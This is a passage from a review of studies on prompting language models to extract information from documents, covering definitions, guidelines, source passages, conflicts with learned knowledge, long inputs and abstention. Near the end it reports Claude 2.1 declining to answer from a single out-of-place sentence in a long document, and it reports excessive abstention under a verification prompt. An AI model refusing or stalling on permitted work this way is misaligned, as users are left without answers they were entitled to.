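Neuberger, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Prompting Strategy for Extracting Process Model Information*, came closest to measuring the kinds of clarity separately. They used GPT-4 to extract mentions of things such as actions and the people who perform them from 45 descriptions of business processes, and then to extract the relations between those mentions. They started from a full zero-shot prompt and changed one part at a time.

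| Change to the prompt | F1, mentions | F1, relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (full prompt) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Remove the definitions | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Make the descriptions very short | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Remove the hints on easily confused cases | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Remove the examples of the output format | −0.22 | −0.07 |

The definitions mattered more than the hints, and very short descriptions kept roughly half of the definitions' benefit. Removing the format examples caused a large loss, mainly because it led to output that the software couldn't read. Rewording the prompts lowered F1 by up to 0.02, so the loss of 0.01 from removing the hints could easily be noise.

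These categories differ from everyday usage. For example, one rule in the prompt counts someone as an actor only if the text also names the action they perform. The model's ability also mattered. With the same full prompt, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.27 on mentions and 0.56 on relations.

### Ordinary and special categories

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, tested whether a better definition of persons, organisations and places would help GPT-5.5 find their names in texts in 52 languages. Their program runs a definition on 15 examples labelled by experts, has a language model rewrite it based on the worst mistakes, and keeps the new version only if the errors decrease. The final definition gave the right answer on 14 of the 15 examples, compared with 7 for a definition that the model rewrote without seeing any mistakes. On new texts, the final definition raised zero-shot F1 only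 from 0.724 to 0.728. The definition probably gave GPT-5.5 little new information about such ordinary categories, and some of the improvement on the 15 examples may have been specific to them.

Kim and colleagues compared the complete human guidelines with a bare prompt containing only a short instruction, the label names and the output format. They scored 100 medical abstracts per dataset, counting an extraction as correct only if its boundaries and label were both exactly right.

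| Dataset | What to find | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | Diseases, under four labels | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | Chemicals and diseases | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | Several types of biomedical entity | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

The guidelines helped far more on NCBI Disease than on BC5CDR, although both involve finding diseases in the same kind of text. This is probably because NCBI Disease has four labels with conventions that even a doctor could not fully work out from the label names. The labels cover specific diseases, classes of disease, disease names that modify another noun, and joint phrases such as "breast and ovarian cancer".

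A low starting score also leaves more room for improvement, but this doesn't account for the whole difference. With the guidelines, GPT-5's shortfall from a perfect F1 score fell by half on NCBI Disease, a quarter on BC5CDR and 8% on BioRED. The guidelines contain rules about boundaries and difficult cases as well as definitions, so the experiment can't show how much the definitions contributed.

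*Privacy Policy Analysis through Prompt Engineering for LLMs* (Goknil, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison between categories. Seven models labelled 3,792 passages from 115 privacy policies with the data practices each passage described. Three zero-shot prompts gave the category names alone, with brief descriptions, or with detailed explanations and keywords. For "first party collection", a company's own gathering of data, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score barely changed across the three prompts (0.85, 0.86 and 0.85), but for "specific audiences" it rose from 0.60 to 0.76 to 0.88.

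The model, passages and prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the categories. The name "specific audiences" doesn't specify which groups count or what a policy has to state about them. The overall F1 rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, although the category that most needed explaining gained 28 points. Labelling passages is simpler than extracting facts from them, but a definition serves the same purpose in both tasks.

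F1 can also stay almost the same when what a model extracts changes. In *How Effectively Do LLMs Extract Feature-Sentiment Pairs from App Reviews?*, Shah, Sabir and colleagues (2024) asked five models to find the app features mentioned in 1,000 user reviews, such as "taking down notes", and the reviewer's attitude to each. A short prompt only made the request, while a long one first explained terms such as "feature". GPT-4 had an exact-match F1 of 0.313 with the short prompt and 0.316 with the long one. But its recall rose from 0.404 to 0.466 and its precision fell from 0.257 to 0.240, so the explanation led it to return more phrases, both right and wrong. Someone who plans to check every item by hand might well prefer the long prompt.

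In Shah and colleagues' figures, the long prompt raised precision from 0.218 to 0.248 in the largest Llama 2 model, although they write that it lowered precision in all the models. The long prompt also raised F1 for neutral attitudes by 2 to 19 points in four of the five models. The annotators marked 964 of the 1,521 features as neutral, so they seem to have used the label broadly, which may need to be stated in the prompt.

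### When the model cannot apply the definition

Goknil and colleagues' results also show what happens when weaker models receive the same definitions. These are the F1 scores over all categories:

| Model | Names only | Brief descriptions | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
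| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Brief descriptions helped every model. Replacing them with detailed explanations helped only GPT-4, and both Llama 2 models then scored lower than they had with the bare names.

The smallest model behaved much as the formula predicts. When the detailed explanations replaced the brief ones, its F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.59 on an unusual category, "specific audiences", but fell from 0.73 to 0.41 on an ordinary one, "first party collection". Goknil and colleagues attribute the drop to "complexity overload", a plausible name for the pattern, but they did not test what causes it.

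On the app reviews, the effect also depended on model size. The long prompt lowered exact-match F1 from 0.205 to 0.175 in the smallest Llama 2 model and from 0.212 to 0.187 in the middle one, but raised it from 0.202 to 0.259 in the largest. A long list of definitions may hurt extraction even for GPT-4. When Neuberger and colleagues split their prompt into several, each covering one type of item, F1 rose by 0.08 for both mentions and relations. Part of that gain may have come from passing the results of one prompt to the next, which directed the model to the relevant parts of the text.

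GPT-3-class models also had trouble with definitions. In *GPT Struct Me*, Sousa, Guimarães and colleagues (2023) extracted events, participants and time expressions from 119 Portuguese news articles. To choose their prompt templates, they tested combinations of the annotators' definition, a list of classes and one worked example on 20 of the articles. Adding the definition to the bare task made the results of GPT-3 and ChatGPT worse overall. The best zero-shot prompts had no definitions, but the best one-shot prompts included the definition, the classes and the example, perhaps because the models needed to see the definition in use before they could follow it. The paper gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and with only 20 articles, a few odd answers could change which template scored best.

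K C, Slavin and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Automated Use Case Component Extraction from Scenarios using ChatGPT*, rewrote the definitions in their prompt. They collected 50 descriptions in which users say what they do in an app, and had ChatGPT extract the parts of a "use case", a standard document that software designers use to describe how a system responds to its users. Two of these parts, data practices and steps, are easy to confuse. A data practice involves the collection, use or sharing of information, and a step is any other action by the user or the system. The original prompt defined both briefly. A second version had fuller definitions, and a third added five examples of each. The researchers checked the output for 16 of the descriptions by hand.

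The fuller definitions mentioned the person or system that acts, and ChatGPT then included it more often. The number of descriptions with data practices that lacked an actor fell from 12 to 2, and the number with steps that lacked an actor fell from 14 to 6. The fuller definitions did much less to stop ChatGPT from confusing data practices with steps. Data practices appeared among the steps for all 16 descriptions with the original prompt and still did for 13 with the fuller definitions, even though the new definition stated that a step is not a data practice. With the examples, the number was 11.

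Across all ten checks, the number of defects fell from 53 to 29 with the fuller definitions and stayed at 29 with the examples. K C and colleagues conclude that defects stayed level or decreased as they refined the prompt, but this doesn't hold for every check, since the number of descriptions with missing data practices rose from 5 to 7 before returning to 5. ChatGPT seems to have used the definitions successfully as a list of details to include, but much less successfully to tell two categories apart.

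Models that reason better probably benefit more from detailed guidelines, because a rule with exceptions has to be worked through case by case. With the full guidelines for NCBI Disease in the prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an F1 of 0.55, while its ordinary chat model had 0.29. GPT-5 scored 0.73 at high reasoning effort and 0.69 at low effort.

### Borderline cases and annotation guidelines

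The people who labelled the app descriptions for K C and colleagues had help that ChatGPT didn't get. After working through five descriptions each, they met to discuss difficult cases and wrote down nine rules. One rule was to leave steps and data practices out of the user's goal, which ChatGPT failed to do in 3 of the 16 descriptions. Even with the rules, the annotators' agreement on the different parts ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In one description of a shopping app, they labelled "reset passwords" as a data practice and "view my account settings" as a step, which would be hard to predict from the definitions.

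Annotation guidelines collect such rules and the definitions in one document. *GoLLIE* (2023) introduced a language model specially trained to follow these guidelines. On unfamiliar extraction tasks, it did better than earlier zero-shot systems, which either ignored the guidelines or lacked this training. The paper leaves to future work better handling of ambiguous and coarse labels, whose names are the least informative.

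Many projects have no guidelines to put in a prompt, so *GuideX* (2025) describes a way to generate them automatically. A model summarizes a document, turns the content into structured fields, writes a guideline for those fields and then extracts the matching facts, which can serve as training data for another model. By 2026, guidelines were also a routine part of some experiments. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026), for example, puts them in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds standing instructions, and supplies each document separately. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that recent general-purpose models can benefit from guidelines without GoLLIE's special training.

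Kim and colleagues also tried to improve the guidelines with 10 labelled abstracts. The model annotated them, compared its answers with the correct ones, and wrote a new rule to address the most common kind of error. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 had overlooked conditions that appeared in a list of symptoms or features, as in "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The new rule was to label each item in such a list. These errors fell from 7 to 1 in the 10 abstracts, and 5 wrong labels of another kind also disappeared, but the rule produced some new false positives.

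On the 100 evaluation abstracts, such revisions typically added only 0.01 to 0.03 to F1, and only Gemini's gains were statistically significant on all three datasets. Neuberger and colleagues' hints on confusing cases had a similarly small effect. Clarifying a few more borderline cases therefore seems to help much less than defining an unusual category. However, the original guidelines already covered many difficult cases, so the revisions could address only the rest.

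Worked examples can also show where a boundary lies. In Shah and colleagues' study, five examples taken from the annotation guidelines raised GPT-4's exact-match F1 from 0.313 to 0.382, a far larger gain than the written explanation produced. The same number of examples lowered ChatGPT's score from 0.290 to 0.268. Like definitions, examples therefore depend on the model's ability to infer the right rule from them.

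### Stating the task and naming the fields

Some improvements that researchers attribute to better definitions seem to come from a better statement of the task. *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction* (Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, with about 15 to 22 billion parameters, on filling in 1,533 values from 61 German mammography reports. The default prompt contained the name of the topic, the possible answers and a general instruction to classify the text. The adapted prompts contained a specific question about each value. The researchers also tried adding one or three examples to the default prompt, and asking for intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the percentage of correct values.

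| Model | Default | Adapted | One example | Three examples | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rombos | 72.9 | 85.3 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 76.3 |
| Lamarck | 68.5 | 81.6 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 72.1 |
| Li-14B | 64.7 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| SOLAR Pro Preview | 61.6 | 64.7 | 45.3 | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Phi-4 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 49.8 |

The adapted prompts helped all five models, especially the three best. Chain-of-thought prompting helped those three a little and made the other two worse. Adding examples lowered every score. Each example contained an entire mammography report, and Dennstädt and colleagues suggest that so much extra text confused these fairly small models.

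They conclude that clear definitions are crucial. But one of the values they discuss in detail, whether a report mentions an earlier mammography, involves no unusual category. The models scored between 55.7% and 72.1% on it with the default prompt and between 62.3% and 96.7% with the adapted one. The default prompt presented it as the title of a topic to be classified as "yes" or "no", while the adapted prompt worded it as a direct question. The adapted prompts also identified the text as a German mammography report, put the parts in a different order and supplied the opening words of the answer. Any of these changes could have contributed to the higher scores.

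The system also chose the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, which can exaggerate differences between prompts. The researchers had no second set of reports to test the new wording on. Rombos's 12-point gain is good evidence that the default prompt was poor, but much weaker evidence that clearer definitions improve answers.

The name of an output field can act as a very short definition. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, used GPT-4 to extract details of research studies from their abstracts, with a label for each detail in the JSON output. They found that "n_participants" worked much better than "study_size", which could refer to the number of people, groups or sites. They tried about 20 prompts for extracting the outcomes of animal experiments. Changing the label from "outcomes" to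 "outcome_measures" and asking for a "complete list" both helped. They also replaced study "arms" with "animal cohorts", because animal researchers rarely use the term "arms".

The team made these observations while writing the prompts, using two abstracts per field of research, and did not score the comparisons. Chance could explain some of the differences. When the team later submitted identical prompts twice, the text answers matched exactly 69% of the time and differed substantially 7% of the time. Numerical answers were the same both times, so chance is less likely to explain the effect of "n_participants" than to explain the changes in the lists of outcomes.

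A model may also fail to follow a clear instruction. GPT-4 was told to return "false" if the abstract lacked the information, but it still gave nonsensical details of the intervention for a paper that had none.

### Results that do not fit

The best zero-shot prompts for extracting events from Sousa and colleagues' news articles did not define "event", even though the annotators used the word in a very specific sense and a definition should have been especially useful. This special category was harder for the model, but defining it did not solve the problem. With the best templates, ChatGPT reached an F1 of 47.2% on events in the test articles, below the 50.4% of an existing language-processing tool. On participants, a more familiar category, it beat the same tool by 43.1% to 23.4%.

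One result for GPT-5.5 is even harder to explain. In Li and colleagues' full system, which also shows the model similar labelled examples and corrected answers, replacing the improved definition of persons, organisations and places with the original one lowered F1 from 0.817 to 0.666. Without the examples and corrections, the same replacement changed F1 by only 0.005. The original definition scored 0.724 on its own, so the examples and corrections appear to have made its results worse. Li and colleagues take the large drop as evidence that the improved definition is essential. Until someone explains the low score of 0.666, the comparison without examples and corrections is a safer guide to the definition's own effect.

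The full system also raised recall from 0.20 to 0.73 on a task with 17 kinds of relation, which are much less familiar than people and places. This fits the explanation, but the same examples and corrections could have caused the improvement.

In the privacy study, when the prompt went from no description of "data retention" to a detailed one, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while the F1 of GPT-4 Turbo, a similar model, fell from 0.65 to 0.48. The margins of error on these scores are between 0.14 and 0.19, so the opposite changes may be due to chance. If they are real, neither the category nor the models' general ability can explain them.

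A more basic problem is that the explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. If a definition helps, one can call the category special, and if it doesn't, one can decide that the category was ordinary or that the model couldn't apply the rule. A fair test would measure both conditions in advance. Two people could label 100 items using only the category names, and the share of items they label differently from the intended answers would estimate $d$. Running the model with and without the definition on the items they label differently, and then on the rest, would estimate $a$ and $h$. Someone with a real extraction task could use the same small trial to decide whether a longer definition is worth including.

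## What changes when the source passage is put in the prompt?

Adding the source passage to a closed-book question changes it from a test of the model's recall to mostly a test of its reading, because the passage supplies the facts. A definition in the prompt only specifies which facts to look for.

Larkpace is fictional, so no model can recall what it collects. But a model that gets only the question may still list what running apps usually collect, such as email address, location, heart rate, contacts and card number. Three of these five items are right, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A model that read the notice carelessly could get the same score. An experimenter therefore needs the model's closed-book score on the same questions to measure how much it gains from reading.

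*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini with and without the source text on 500 questions from each of two datasets. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right phrase anywhere. On SQuAD, where each answer is a piece of a Wikipedia article, accuracy was 49% without the article and 99% with it. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, accuracy rose only from 42% to 58%, so having the facts in the prompt is not always enough for the model to answer correctly.

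Shaier mainly wanted to find out whether repeating the question helps. Asking it three or five times in one prompt changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, with or without the source passage. This is a null result for a single model, but it suggests that the remaining errors on HotpotQA didn't come from overlooking the question.

The closed-book scores also show that models can answer many reading-test questions without the passage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encountered this problem in 2023 when it had Claude write questions to test recall over long documents. Claude could propose questions that it was able to answer without any document, such as what the Department of Transportation does.

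### One passage, many kinds of question

*What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss, 2021) kept the passage fixed, so any change in accuracy had to come from the question or the instruction. The passage was a 1973 news story about robbers who pushed a furniture salesman, John Hug, down an elevator shaft. The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed the story in 1976 as a test of language understanding and written 25 questions about it. The best of six GPT-3 models got four questions clearly wrong and gave arguable answers to another five.

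The researchers then added their own questions. The model almost always answered correctly when the story stated the fact, as with Hug's age, or when the model had to combine the story with common knowledge, such as which country Brooklyn is in. It often failed at arithmetic and at some hypothetical questions. When asked what would have happened if Hug had been on the second floor, it answered that the elevator car would have crushed him.

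The wording of the question caused one failure. After two sentences stating that a shoe store sells shoes and a book store sells books, the model followed the pattern and answered that a "downtown Brooklyn store" sells "Brooklyn", even though the passage made clear that the store sold furniture.

Summers-Stay and colleagues compared three prompts for McCarthy's questions. The first had only the story and the question, the second added an instruction to answer from the passage, and the third also asked the model to indicate if there was not enough information. Together, the four models without instruction tuning gave 59, 65 and 66 correct answers out of 100 with the three prompts, in order. The two instruction-tuned models gave 39, 37 and 37 out of 50. The researchers suggest that the instruction only told the tuned models to do what they already did. The totals are a rough guide at best,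 because the test used a single passage and loose grading.

### When the passage contradicts what the model learned

If a company revises its privacy notice after a model's training ends, the model should extract the new facts even if it learned the old ones. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts between passages and what a model had learned. They took questions that the model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917.

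Let $p_o$ be the share of questions for which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

A model that gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30 has an $M_R$ of 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, although a conflict can cause those too.

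When passages were altered to support a different answer, models trained on the Natural Questions dataset still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA up to 75%. The memorization ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The altered passages caused part of the problem, since human graders found the intended answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals.

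Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on large sets of questions and answers, rather than prompting GPT-3-class models. Memorization was worst on questions from the training data or similar to it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) infers that the effect came almost entirely from fine-tuning. Its models gave memorized answers only 2% to 15% of the time when the input included several retrieved passages, even when all the passages contained the substitute answer.

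GPT-3.5 also sometimes answered from memory when the passage contradicted it. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003 on facts it could state correctly without a passage. One altered passage named Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, but the model still answered Lady Gaga. The table shows the memorization ratio for several zero-shot prompts.

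| Prompt | Reading comprehension | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 22.5% |
| "Based on the given text" added to the question | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| Instruction to use the passage | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| Passage attributed to "Bob", question about Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Bob and the instruction together | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Asking for Bob's opinion may work because knowing who performed at the Super Bowl isn't enough to work out what Bob thinks. With the plain prompt, worked examples containing false facts cut the ratio for reading comprehension from 35.2% to 7.0%, while ordinary true examples raised it to 53.3%. In the true examples, the model's memory and the passage give the same answer, so the examples don't show which one to use.

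The prompts helped relation extraction less, raising F1 from 81.0% to 84.7% at best. The exact-match score for reading comprehension rose from 6.2% to 48.6%, but much of this gain probably came from shorter answers. On unaltered passages, exact match rose from 11.1% to 57.2% even though slightly fewer answers contained the right phrase.

Newer models tend to make the opposite error. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the facts were obscure, so the models may not have learned some of the correct answers in training. But even for the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models gave the false answer at least 94% of the time.

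Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question and the sentence then arrived as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to displace. Jeripity Venkata estimates that a tenfold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views cut GPT-5.5's odds of adopting the false answer by about 58%.

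The wording of the task made a larger difference. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when instructed to answer only from the document, but at rates ranging from 6% to 71% when instructed to use their own knowledge.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested such instructions when the passage may be wrong. For each question about a news event, they had a model write a true passage, one supporting a planted false answer, and one without the answer. A baseline prompt allowed the tested model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to resolve any conflict by giving the answer it believed correct. The Verify prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage or abstain. The table covers events from before the models' training ended. Its closed-book column is calculated from the number of questions each model got right without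 a passage.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with a true passage, baseline → Verify | Planted answers with a false passage, baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 92.3% → 62.5% | 42.7% → 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 33.9% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.8% | 84.2% → 65.8% | 82.1% → 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5% | 82.9% → 65.0% | 80.8% → 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 77.4% → 55.9% | 79.9% → 86.8% |

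The Verify prompt made both outcomes worse for every model. GPT-5.1 did worse with this prompt and a true passage than with no passage, almost entirely because it abstained. With a false passage, it often gave the planted answer to questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

The likely cause is Verify's instruction to give the passage priority, rather than its request for a check. Lai and Huang tested the two instructions separately on 902 questions about more recent events. The priority instruction alone increased the share of planted answers, and adding the request for a check reduced that share in all five models they compared. A different prompt, which warned about misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced.

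The baseline figures also show how reliable a source has to be before it is worth adding. GPT-5.1 was right 92.3% of the time with a true passage and at most 57.3% of the time with a false one. If $t$ is the share of passages that are true, they raise accuracy above the closed-book level only if

$$92.3\,t + 57.3\,(1-t) > 77.9$$

which requires $t$ to be above 0.59. A model that knew less would benefit from less reliable passages.

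All of this assumes that the user wants the truth about the world. In information extraction, the right answer is whatever the document states, even if the document is wrong, so newer models' tendency to follow a passage is mostly an advantage. For someone reading a revised privacy notice, a prompt that tells the model to favor its own knowledge would be a mistake, because the model might give terms from the old version.

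Recent models also seem to reproduce false input almost as faithfully as true input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on writing sentences from structured facts, the reverse of extraction. A judge model rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, and sentences written from false facts scored only 0.05 lower than those written from true ones. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative made no useful difference. Another judge model put the gap at 0.18, but it agreed less well with human raters.

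The test may understate the effect of real conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training. The statements came from local Czech and Slovak topics, and even the best model correctly sorted them into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time. Many of the false ones may therefore not have contradicted anything the model had learned. When Llama 4 Scout had learned the correct fact, it sometimes corrected the input. For example, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote 1620.

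### Irrelevant text and long documents

A correct passage can also fail to help because of the text around it. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems made GPT-3-class models solve fewer of them. Irrelevant text can disrupt recall too. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which, in more than 60% of cases, six models disregarded an answer they had learned when the prompt began with another passage, even an unrelated one.

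Irrelevant text does the most harm when it resembles the relevant text. In *END*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B to find an item described by five attributes, such as colour, material and brand. The prompt had one segment with the answer and 12 without it. The researchers varied how many attributes the 12 segments shared with the one containing the answer, then doubled the length of the prompt by adding random text.

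| Attributes shared with the right segment | Accuracy, about 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, about 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With four shared attributes, the model did no better than picking one of the 13 segments at random. Two other small models did better on a similar test, with accuracies of 0.52 and 0.25. The random text made little difference when the segments were easy to tell apart, but it lowered accuracy by up to 20 points when they were similar. A prompt containing the privacy notices of two similar apps would pose the same kind of difficulty.

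Llama's activations still contained information about which text was useful. Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations, used it to discard most of the irrelevant text, and raised accuracy in the hardest condition from 0.07 to 0.68. Removing similar but irrelevant documents before extraction should therefore help small models, though the test is artificial and current large models may need it less.

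The position of the relevant text also affects accuracy. In the best-known result, from *Lost in the Middle* by Liu and colleagues (2023), accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant text was at the beginning or end of a long input and lowest when it was in the middle. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* by Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) summarizes this result.

Many later models got nearly perfect scores on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks for one sentence hidden in a long unrelated text. Chroma, a database company, argues that this test is too easy because the model can usually match words in the question with words in the hidden sentence. Chroma kept task difficulty constant, varied only the input length, and found that 18 models performed unevenly as length increased. It has a commercial interest in this result because its database lets developers retrieve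 short passages instead of sending whole documents.

In a test with no connection to a database vendor, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026, *Not All Needles Are Found*) found that results depended heavily on the model. They inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's novels so that models could not answer from memory, and they varied the length of the text and the position of the facts, with ten settings for each. Some questions asked for a stated fact and others for a simple inference.

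| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts, all lengths → longest | Inferences, all lengths → longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% → 99.0% | 98.5% → 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% → 99.0% | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 96.4% → 89.0% | 95.8% → 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% → 68.0% | 58.5% → 48.0% |

Gemini and DeepSeek lost almost no accuracy in the middle. Claude Haiku still showed the U-shaped curve, and its inference accuracy fell to nearly 50% in the middle. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on stated facts dropped to about 80% at the halfway point. By late 2025, the problem had therefore largely disappeared in some models but not in all of them. Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 among its current models in November 2026, although it also offered much stronger ones.

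Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also placed ten facts in the longest input each model could take. GPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the start or end of the input, and none when they were clustered around the middle. This result needs repeating, because each arrangement was run only once per prompt and a single refusal could have produced all ten failures. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili describe a statistical test with a $p$-value of about 0.00001 as mathematical confirmation of a structural weakness, but the test treats the ten answers in a run as independent.

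### When the answer is not in the passage

Sometimes the document doesn't contain the requested fact, and the correct output is an empty field or a statement that the information is missing. FaithEval, a benchmark that *Thomson* (2026) uses to test models on incomplete material, has 2,400 questions of this kind. One example asks whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the text gives the 2009 number only for driving alone, and its carpooling data is from 2015. Because the text is on the right topic, a model can easily guess.

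An instruction can make a model much more likely to abstain when the text lacks the answer. Zhou and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 multiple-choice questions along with web pages that sometimes lacked the answer, and included "I don't know" among the options. With a plain prompt, the model chose that option for only 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. Adding "based on the given text" raised this to 65.3%, and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion" together with an instruction raised it to 87.8%. The model still got every answerable question right. But there were only 113 questions, and choosing an option called "I don't know" is easier than deciding to leave a field empty.

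The same change of wording did make the weaker Llama-2-7B less accurate on answerable questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on them fell from 56.5% to 43.5%, while its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 69.4% to 91.8%.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found a similar trade-off in one of four models when they added an instruction not to make anything up and to admit when the text had no answer. GPT-5-mini's faithfulness score, where 100% means no fabrication, rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but its accuracy on stated facts fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. At the longest input, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 72.0%. The other three models' accuracy changed little. DeepSeek's faithfulness rose by 4.5 points, while Gemini's and Claude's hardly changed.

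Whether such an instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the answer is missing. Suppose that it raises accuracy by $g$ points on unanswerable questions and lowers it by $l$ points on answerable ones. It then improves overall accuracy if the share of unanswerable questions is above

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If GPT-5-mini's faithfulness score is taken as its accuracy on unanswerable questions, $g$ is 15.7 points and $l$ is 6.1, so the threshold is 28%. At the longest input, $g$ and $l$ are both 17 points, so the threshold is 50%. An organisation that considers an invented fact worse than a missing one would accept the instruction at a share below the threshold.

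Claude 2.1, released in 2023, was an extreme case of excessive caution. When Anthropic hid single sentences in very long documents and asked about them, the model answered only 27% of the questions correctly. Willison (2023) reports in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* that the score rose to 98% when Anthropic started the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

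The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes one test in which a sentence in the middle of a legal text declared 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day", and Claude would not confirm the holiday when a user asked about it. Anthropic said that training the model on complex documents to reduce inaccuracies had made it reluctant to answer from one sentence that looked out of place. If so, the 27% reflected unwillingness to answer more than inability to find the sentence. The added words asked the model to quote the document, which requires less confidence that the sentence is true than answering the question does.

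The original technique no longer works on Claude models from version 4.6 onward, which return an error if a developer supplies the beginning of the final reply. For long documents, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a similar technique of asking the model for relevant quotes before the main task. The guide gives no measurements, so it isn't clear how much this helps current models.

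### Splitting, placing and labelling the passage

Developers often split long documents to save space or keep the model focused. In *Large Language Models*, Rodriguez, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with GPT-4 Turbo on 33 app privacy policies. They first removed paragraphs unrelated to personal data. The model then had to identify which types of personal data each policy mentioned collecting or sharing.

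| Contents of each prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy, all data types | 0.847 | 0.926 | 0.885 |
| One paragraph, all data types | 0.837 | 0.948 | 0.889 |
| Whole policy, one data type | 0.919 | 0.756 | 0.829 |
| One paragraph, one data type | 0.871 | 0.374 | 0.523 |

Recall fell by as much as 59.6% from its starting value when the researchers split the text and also asked about one data type at a time. When they only split the text, recall rose slightly.

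Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model needs broader context. That can't be the whole explanation, because single paragraphs worked well when the prompt listed all the data types. The list may have helped by showing the model which categories it had to choose between. Asking about a single type also seems to have made the model more selective, since precision rose as recall fell. The experiment doesn't show why combining single paragraphs with single-type questions worked so much worse than either change alone.

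The position of the policy mattered much less. F1 was 0.863 with the policy before the question and 0.855 with it after. Telling the model that the text was a privacy policy and putting it in quotation marks had earlier raised F1 from 0.848 to 0.863. Differences this small, measured on only 33 policies, may not hold for other policies.

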